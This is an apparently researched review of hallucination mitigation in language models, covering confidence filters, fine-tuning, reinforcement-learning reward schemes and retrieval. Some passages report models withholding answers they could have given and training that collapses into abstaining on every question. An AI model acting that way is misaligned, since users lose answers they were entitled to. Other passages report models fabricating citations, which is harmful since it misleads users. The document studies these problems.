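| 50% | 565 | 135 | 300 | 430 | 160 | −650 |
| 75% | 445 | 55 | 500 | 390 | 280 | −50 |
| 90% | 285 | 15 | 700 | 270 | 240 | 150 |

Raising the threshold from zero to 50% removes 240 wrong answers and only 60 correct ones. Raising it to 75% removes another 80 wrong answers and 120 correct ones, and raising it to 90% removes another 40 wrong answers and 160 correct ones. Each step removes more correct answers per wrong answer than the one before, so the last steps make sense only when errors are very harmful. For each penalty, the formula's threshold gives the highest score.

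This works because the confidence scores are calibrated and also differ between answers. If the model reported 62.5% confidence in every answer, it would still be calibrated, since it gets 62.5% of the questions right, but any threshold would keep either all of its answers or none. If it instead reported 98%, 95%, 90% and 70% for the four groups, the order would be right but the numbers too high. A 75% threshold would then withhold only the last group, and the score at *L* = 3 would be 160 instead of 280. Developers can fix this by testing the model on questions with known answers and replacing each reported confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. This corrects the scale of the scores but can't improve their order.

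Kalai and colleagues also warn against using calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, as a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question falsely but reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, even though it misinforms every user who ignores the reported confidence.

### Signals of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and takes almost no extra computation. But this is the probability of one particular wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but split it between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so that none of them scores highly. Long answers also score lower than short ones, because each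 extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is a single letter. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used 500 of them to see how later training affects these probabilities in four families of small open models. Moon measured overconfidence, which is the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of questions the model got right. Overconfidence rose by 9.3 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and preference optimisation, in which it learns which of two replies people or other models prefer. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 also shows worse calibration after later training.

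Kadavath and others introduced a variant called P(True) in 2022. In Moon's version, the system shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks it to choose one of two letters to indicate whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of both letters. This takes one or two short extra calls, and the result depends less on how the model phrased the answer. The raw figure still needs recalibration before the system can compare it with a threshold. Both signals also require token probabilities, which a company selling access to a closed model can withhold.

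Any user can instead ask a chatbot how sure it is, which adds one sentence to the output. Moon cites earlier work finding that models tend to overstate their confidence. Their decisions to answer or abstain also have surprisingly little to do with the confidence they state. When Moon told the small models to abstain below a given confidence threshold, they answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

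A system can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, without needing token probabilities or an honest self-report. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and that disagreement would have been a good reason to withhold all three. However, generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and a word-for-word comparison counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

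Semantic entropy compares their meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it as a way of detecting hallucinations in a *Nature* paper in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows their method in three steps:

1. The model answers the question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second, smaller model judges whether each answer implies the other. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group.
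3. If a share *p* of the answers falls in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups.

If all five answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which four answers say a bank's profit rose and one says it didn't. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 0.50. Three answers with three different birthdays would give ln 3, or about 1.10.

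How much the model's answers agree depends on how much randomness the developer allows. With too little, the model repeats itself whether or not it has learned the fact, and with too much, even well-known facts look doubtful. A long answer may mix true and false claims, so a system has to test each claim separately. The number of answers sampled also varies. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 for each prompt, which would be expensive for a chatbot that many people use.

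A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the question and producing the answer. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, but training one requires access to the model's internal workings and a suitable set of answers already marked as right or wrong.

### When a model repeats the same false answer

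Agreement between repeated answers is a good sign of knowledge only if false answers vary. If a model picks a birthday at random, two attempts will match about once in 365 times. If it gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, two attempts will both give that date 81% of the time, and five attempts will all give it 59% of the time. If the model copied the error from its training data and always repeats it, more attempts will not reveal it.

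*The Confidence Manifold* tested this weakness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that models may have picked up from human writing. The average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so the wrong answers were slightly less consistent. But in a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong one would have the higher entropy only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For probes, the corresponding figure ranged from 77% to 92%. This suggests that the activations held some information about errors that the model repeated with confidence.

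TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for semantic entropy because its questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Entropy should do better on obscure birthdays, where a model has no particular wrong answer to repeat. TruthfulQA may also overstate how well probes work, since they could partly learn what a popular misconception looks like, which would not help them detect an invented date.

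The same failure can occur when a model works from documents. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) presents a filter that averages three measures: agreement between three answers, similarity between the answers to the original question and a reworded one, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The filter withholds the answer if the average is below 0.45. On ten questions where two documents contradicted each other, the right response was to abstain, but the filter let through seven answers each from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had picked one document's answer and kept to it, even when Hintsanen reworded the question. Ten questions and two older models are not enough to estimate how common this is.

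### The open-rubric experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The paper names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its published code, lists GPT-5.2.) Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then saw each question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it gave "I don't know". The baseline was the average result of the same two answers without the check.

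Kalai and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt: a "closed rubric", which gave the model only the question, and an "open rubric", which also stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining. They used thresholds and credits equivalent to penalties of *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9. A smaller trial that stated the penalty itself gave similar results. At *L* = 0, the open rubric told the model never to abstain, so the judge picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. The model never saw the penalty under the closed rubric, so they rescored the same answers at each value of *L*.

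The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

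With a closed rubric, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models (the *L* = 0 column) but raised all their scores at *L* = 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check improved every score, including accuracy, so the same developer would have no reason to reject it. Kalai and colleagues see this as the main advantage of stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

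The closed-rubric scores also show how many correct answers were lost to the check. Subtracting the score at *L* = 1 from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The check reduced that share from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 lost about one correct answer for every four wrong ones it avoided, and Gemini 3 Pro lost about one for every two. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld answers at random, it would have lost about five correct answers for every two wrong ones it avoided.

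These ratios give a rough standard for judging pruning. If a pruned version of GPT-5 reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points, it could lose at most about 7 points of accuracy and still match this check, which needs no change to the weights. A better confidence signal would make the standard stricter.

The same shares of correct and wrong answers give approximate closed-rubric scores at higher penalties, although rounding makes the figures for *L* = 9 uncertain by almost 0.1:

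| Model | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 → 0.34 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 → 0.00 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 → −0.09 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 → −0.26 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

The check helped every model at these penalties, but at *L* = 9 all four would still have done better by never answering. To score above zero at *L* = 9, a model must get more than 90% of the answers it gives right. Even after the check, only about 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 75% of GPT-5's were right.

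Stating the penalty in the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues report that without the check, all four models still had negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had told it to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. Kalai and colleagues also report that in all but one case the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough to make up for their overconfidence.

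At *L* = 1, the check alone did at least as well as the instruction alone for most of the models. GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check alone and 0.18 with the instruction alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.52 and 0.46, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored about the same either way. Using both gave the best results, but the check needs three calls to the model instead of one. The experiment cost $2,779, including $950 for Grok 4. Kalai and colleagues chose the check for its simplicity and note that other methods may be more effective or cheaper.

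### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model may abstain more when a prompt mentions a confidence threshold without actually applying that threshold. Moon separates three requirements for applying it: the model must be able to abstain, compare the threshold with its probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. To test these, Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of the small open models, which have 3 to 8 billion weights.

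The wording of the prompt affected how often the models abstained far more than the threshold did. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase actually lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of confidence. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

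Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate the probability that its answer was correct, only compare a given probability with the threshold. The prompt showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average result was 0.04. A model that followed the rule less sharply could score well below 1, but 0.04 is close to no response to the threshold.

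These models were small, and the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment clearly responded more to the threshold. Still, Moon's results are a reason not to treat a high abstention rate as evidence of good judgement, particularly when "I abstain" is one of only two replies the prompt permits. Moon also summarises *RiskEval*, a 2026 study in which abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose, although applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores.

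Keeping the threshold outside the model is more predictable. The model always drafts an answer, and ordinary software compares its confidence score with *t*, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. Moon tried this with recalibrated P(True) scores. When the scores were recalibrated on the test questions, the method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA questions and tested on PopQA questions, the method did worse than the prompt at 75%. Developers face the same difficulty because they can't collect marked answers for every kind of question users will ask.

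### The cost of abstaining too often

A system abstains too often when it withholds answers whose chance of being right is above the threshold. Withholding an answer that is certain to be right forgoes 1 point, whatever the penalty for errors, while a wrong answer loses *L* points. A high penalty can therefore hide how useless a system is. In the hypothetical model above, the best possible score at *L* = 9 is 150 points for 1,000 questions. A system that never answered would score only 150 points less, but its users would miss 285 correct answers. Readers can notice this only if the number of correct answers is reported with the score.

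Large models can make this mistake too. Moon reports that in a study by Kumaran and others (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Unless its chance of being right was below 10% on nearly half of the questions, it withheld answers it should have given. Moon's own models, which abstained on 91% of questions with the strict prompt, got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer. Some of those answers were too doubtful to pass a 75% threshold, but the models still withheld many correct ones.

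In Hintsanen's tests, telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked very well on questions they couldn't answer. Neither model gave a false answer in 50 questions. But each also declined one of the ten questions that the supplied text did answer. A developer would need to test many more answerable questions to estimate how often the instruction makes a model decline a question it could have answered.

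Hintsanen's filter caused no such losses when the text contained the answer, but it would let through almost no answers to closed-book questions, which come without documents. A third of its score depends on how much of the answer appears in the supplied text, so this part is always zero when there is no text. On 100 TruthfulQA questions without documents, the filter withheld between 98 and 100 answers from each model. Hintsanen counted this as a success because the test treated any answer as a hallucination, even a true one.

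## Fine-tuning: training the model to say what it knows

Unlike a confidence filter, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model itself to abstain. But it can also lead the model to give more false answers. The outcome depends on the training examples and which responses are rewarded.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers without checking whether the model learned the facts in them during pretraining. If it didn't, the examples train it to state things it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages hallucination.

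Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and sorted the questions into four categories, from "HighlyKnown" (always right) to "Unknown" (never right). Then they fine-tuned the model on training sets with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other closed-book questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Errors also increased on types of question that were not in the training set.

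Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other questions it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. They count only wrong answers to such questions as hallucinations, which is a narrower definition than the one used here. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and got up to 93% of the test questions right. As it then learned the new facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points. Two larger models followed the same pattern.

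| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | within 1.5 points of 94.6% | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers stopped the model from learning new facts, which suits developers who want to teach a format or a style. Self-distillation let the model learn new facts with much less damage to what it already knew. Developers first train the model on known facts for one pass and keep a frozen copy. They then train the model on all the data, penalizing it for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. Both methods also helped when training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies. Accuracy on known facts fell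 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

Kaplan and colleagues also question the usual explanation, that a model trained to answer every question learns to guess. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had name-like labels, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds of label should do equal harm. After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with name-like labels but by no more than 4 with random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 and 2.1 points, and labels that mixed name fragments with random characters caused a loss between the two.

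They suggest that a model stores a fact as a link between its internal representation of the subject and the answer. "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar representations, so strengthening the link from Bergadena to Greece also strengthens the link from Milan to Greece. This fits the results well. But the model could answer every test question before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning also makes a model guess more about facts it never learned. Both explanations may be true.

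The finding also matters for pruned models, because developers often fine-tune a model after pruning to repair the damage, and the fine-tuning data may contain facts that the model has lost.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

In a small further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then abstained on many test questions, and longer training no longer lowered its accuracy on the ones it answered. A method called R-Tuning is based on the same idea. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a version of it for comparison in *TruthRL*:

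1. The model answers each training question 256 times, with some randomness.
2. If none of the answers is correct, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer. Otherwise the reference answer stays.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the resulting mixture.

The labels apply only to the model that produced them, since another model will lack different facts. The test for knowledge is also very lenient. A model that gives the right answer only 1% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.99^256) of failing all 256 attempts, so the procedure will usually treat the question as known and train the model to answer it. Requiring half of the attempts to be right would be stricter and would match the threshold for an error penalty of 1.

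Relabelling a whole answer works for short questions, but a long reply may contain one doubtful claim among ten sound ones. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) aims to handle claims individually. It splits each training reply into sentences, extracts their factual claims and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1 for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that depends on an earlier one inherits the earlier sentence's risk if that is higher. During fine-tuning, PRISM leaves out the usual training signal for doubtful claims and adds a penalty, scaled by a coefficient, when the model gives the words in those claims a high probability.

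The penalty applies only if the training word is the model's first choice and would still be after its probability was multiplied by one minus the risk. For example, if a word has a probability of 90% and its closest rival has 5%, a risk of 0.4 would lower the word to 54% and raise the rival to 23%, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.8 would lower the word to 18% and raise the rival to 41%, so the penalty doesn't apply. A completely unsupported claim therefore never receives the penalty, and PRISM deals with it only by leaving it out.

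Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with standard fine-tuning on three open models. PRISM raised the average of three factual scores from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Average scores on general tests did not fall, although Qwen3-8B got slightly worse at mathematics. On Qwen3-8B, two earlier methods produced most of the same factual gain. The half-point gain on Qwen3-4B is small enough to be chance. It also depended on the penalty's strength, and two of the four strengths tried scored below standard fine-tuning.

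PRISM's results provide little evidence about closed-book questions, because the model received five retrieved passages with each PopQA and TriviaQA question, and the third score measures agreement with a supplied text. Xu and colleagues also report single percentages that don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so we can't tell whether PRISM is a valid way to reduce hallucination.

### Learning from preferences and rewards

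Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and people or software check their claims. Developers pair a more accurate response with a less accurate one and train the model to make the more accurate one more probable. Because the model wrote both responses, this avoids training it to imitate facts it never learned. Xu and colleagues describe variants that score each sentence (FactAlign) or compare individual claims (APEFT). For short questions, the comparisons can also teach the model to abstain, by ranking a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

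Reinforcement learning gives every response a numerical reward, so developers can specify how much worse an error is than an abstention. The table shows several reward schemes.

| Scheme | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | When abstaining earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | Never |
| Ternary, as in TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | Chance of being right below 50% |
| Adjustable penalty | 1 | 0 | −*L* | Chance of being right below *L*/(1 + *L*) |
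| Label-based, if the question is labelled unknown | −1 | 1 | −1 | Always |

TruthRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary scheme gives every response the same reward, so the model learns nothing about abstaining. The ternary scheme gives the abstentions a positive advantage.

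When some answers are correct, the effect depends on how many are correct and how many are wrong. With five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is 3/8, so the abstention's reward of 0 is below average and abstaining becomes less probable. With one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −5/8 and abstaining becomes more probable. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain on exactly those questions that it gets wrong more often than right. Under the formula used by Wei, Yang and colleagues, a group with a correct answer discourages abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although they write that any such group does.

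The next table gives their closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages of all questions, averaged over four benchmarks. RLKF trains the model on preferences about what it can and cannot answer.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
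| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL (ternary reward) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Compared with the prompt alone, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by 19.6 points and correct answers by 12.2 points. Withholding the original model's answers at random would have lost about 11.8 points of correct answers for the same reduction in wrong ones, so R-Tuning fails the test for a valid mitigation here. The relabelling is probably not the cause, because standard fine-tuning had already caused most of the loss in correct answers. Compared with standard fine-tuning, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by 41.7 points and correct answers by only 4.9 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, where standard fine-tuning did less damage, R-Tuning did better than random withholding.

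On Llama, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and correct answers by 1.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 48.5 and 4.1 points. Part of this gain came from reinforcement learning in general, which raised Llama's accuracy to 36.7% under the binary reward. Compared with that model, TruthRL lost about one correct answer for every seven or eight wrong ones it avoided, which is still a good ratio. A fair test would compare TruthRL with the untrained model withholding its least confident answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over more answers also reduced the untrained model's errors, without lowering its accuracy. Even so, TruthRL lost only 1.1 points of correct answers on Llama, so withholding answers could do very little better, and TruthRL is probably a valid mitigation on these questions.

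About 60% of the answers the trained Llama model gave were right, which is enough for a positive score at *L* = 1 but not at *L* = 3, where the threshold is 75%. A developer who wants a different penalty has to retrain the model. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead presents a method that lets users set a target confidence for a single model.

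Rewarding abstention can also teach a model to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports that this often happened with simple abstention rewards. Early in training, the groups of responses from which the model learns to abstain mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so any abstention reward above the reward for errors makes abstaining more probable. Making the abstention reward smaller doesn't help, because in a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1 however small the gap between the rewards. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the rewards can no longer move the model back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse.

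*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search the web, and gives them a small reward for abstaining on questions they often get right and a larger one on questions they rarely get right. It adds a penalty if a model starts to abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

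### False facts in the reasoning

Most of these schemes grade only the final answer. Many current models first write out a chain of reasoning, which may contain false statements even when the answer is correct. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then gives the right answer, the reward makes the whole response more likely, including the false statement.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) measured the effect in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and a set about stories and articles that the models had to learn first. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal compared how often the models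 chose the false statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

After the reward, the models chose their own false answers to the training questions 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was 0.17 points for false answers to questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. The models memorised statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. They also chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option. A second pass through the data did not remove the memorised statements, and a mild penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

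The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. With rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct response in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6. If seven of the eight are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

These results don't measure how many more false answers users would receive. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a model may choose a false statement from a list without producing it when answering freely. However, they found that the statement's probability as a free answer also rose. The same kind of training improved accuracy on new questions, by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on the other dataset after two passes, so the total number of wrong answers may still have fallen. The extraction also relied on a language model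 to decide which statements were false. TruthRL's rewards also depend only on the final response, so they offer no obvious protection against this problem.

### Where fake citations begin

Naboulsi's preregistered study also measured fabricated citations at each stage of training. Its twelve models were four versions of each of three open models: pretrained, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and final. Across 43,200 responses, fabrication rose steeply with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Supervised fine-tuning teaches by imitation, so rewards in the later stages cannot explain the first and largest rise.

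Only 5% to 21% of the pretrained models' responses contained any citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions. The estimated rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7% on questions about obscure but real sources therefore partly reflects more frequent citation. Among the further-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%.

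Rewards could still reinforce the habit. Naboulsi trained a preference model on surface features of citations, without data on whether the sources existed, and it ranked the further-trained models' responses higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A grader that counts sources without checking them would also favor those responses. Instructions also helped. The share of responses with citations fell from 67.7% under a neutral prompt to 31.9% under one stating that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

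The measurements have weaknesses. An automatic search of citation databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, so a language model with web access had to review most of the citations, and a single annotator provided the labels used to check that model. If fabrication was concentrated on obscure sources, as predicted, the study had a 73% chance of detecting it. Adding three more model versions raised this chance to 83%, and the pattern still did not appear. The study tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial systems.

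### Whether learned abstention carries over to new topics

A chatbot will face questions on topics that its abstention training never covered, and tests of whether abstention transfers to new topics give mixed results. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and found that the ability was hard to transfer to other subjects. Reinforcement learning also made the models overconfident. The model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) abstained more on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, although its training had not covered them, but it hardly abstained at all on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

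*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that learned abstention transfers poorly between subjects and models, and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A company that adapts a model to its own data may therefore undo some of its training to abstain without noticing.

Some of these tests also measure a skill other than knowing which facts one lacks. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, includes mathematics problems with essential information deleted. A careful reader can tell from the text that these problems have no answer. But the wording of a question about an obscure birthday does not show whether a particular model has learned the date, so success on the mathematics problems would be weak evidence that a model can recognize which birthdays it does not know.

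*You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It trained a probe to abstain while leaving a model with 7 billion weights unchanged, then tested the probe on a different dataset. The probe's abstention score still ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one about 93% of the time. The losses came from the choice of answer and from the rule that turned the score into a decision. In another transfer test, the trained probe got 68.2% of its decisions right, slightly below the 70.2% that the unchanged model achieved when the prompt offered abstention as an option. Both datasets test common sense or reading instead of recall, but the result matches the difficulty with recalibrating confidence scores, where a score may still rank questions well on a new topic even though its cut-off no longer fits.

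## Retrieval: answering from documents

Retrieval can supply the right answer, whereas a confidence filter or training to abstain can only stop a model from giving a false one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, and the model answers from that text. The weights no longer have to hold the fact, so the system can answer questions about things that the training text never mentioned or that have changed since. Some researchers go further and train models with an external fact store from the start.

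Retrieval works very well on short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 got about 49% right without the consistency check.

Search also brings weaker models closer to stronger ones. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the closed-book part of the FACTS suite and 73.2% on the part that allows search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts use different questions, so these figures show only roughly what search adds. Still, they suggest that a model that knows fewer facts, perhaps because of pruning, can make up much of the difference by looking things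 up, provided it searches when it needs to and reads the results faithfully.

### From question to cited answer

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) describes the usual design as a "retrieve-then-read pipeline". With citations added, it has five steps:

1. **Forming the query.** The model, or the software around it, decides whether to search and turns the question into search terms.
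2. **Searching.** A search engine or retriever returns candidate documents. A dense retriever converts the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's.
3. **Selecting passages.** Whole documents are often too long for the prompt, so software splits them into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones.
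4. **Filling the prompt.** The software gives the model the passages and the question, often with an instruction to rely on the passages.
5. **Answering.** The model writes an answer and cites a source for each claim.

Each step can fail in its own way. The table shows what could happen with the SimpleQA question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right answer is Michio Sugeno.

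| Failure | Possible result |
|---|---|
| No search | The model names someone from memory, perhaps with an invented citation. |
| Wrong passage | The model names the winner from another year and cites a real page. |
| Incomplete passage | The page describes the award but the passage omits the winners, so the model guesses or abstains. |
| Passage overridden by parametric knowledge | The passage names Sugeno, but the model gives a different name that it associates with the award. |
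| Citation that does not support the claim | The model correctly names Sugeno but cites a page that doesn't mention him. |

The choice of query limits what a search can find. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system for checking answers and compares two ways to choose the query. One uses the user's question, on the assumption that the results will contain everything needed to answer it. The other drafts queries from the claims in an answer, so it can find evidence about details that are not in the question.

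A good query can still bring back bad results. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. Models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer the questions in its hardest set correctly. A false answer based on a bad page is harder to notice than one from memory, because it comes with a real link.

Passages can be incomplete even when the search finds the right document. Fan and colleagues point out that Serper, a common search service, returns only short extracts from web pages. The sentence that answers the question may be further down the page, or in a table or footnote.

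A model that relies on its parametric knowledge over a passage may still give a true answer, as in the *HalluLens* example of the Olympics on Mars. But if that knowledge is out of date and the document is current, the answer will be false. Developers can tell the model to use only the passages, and researchers have tried pruning models or suppressing their parametric knowledge for a similar purpose. These methods make the answer depend more on what the search found.

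*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how much that can reduce accuracy. In the study, a model was told to answer only from the supplied text and then given three true but irrelevant passages. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Its accuracy without passages was 83.7%, about six points higher than with ordinary retrieved passages. Without passages, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but with them it replied "Not enough information". The test without passages needed a different instruction, so the comparison isn't exact. The questions concerned well-known subjects, so retrieval had little to add. On obscure subjects, a model would know fewer of the answers from memory, so it would lose fewer correct answers by abstaining.

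### When the retrieved text is insufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do when a search finds relevant text that isn't enough to answer the question. It calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The text doesn't have to be true, so a system can judge whether it is sufficient without knowing the right answer.

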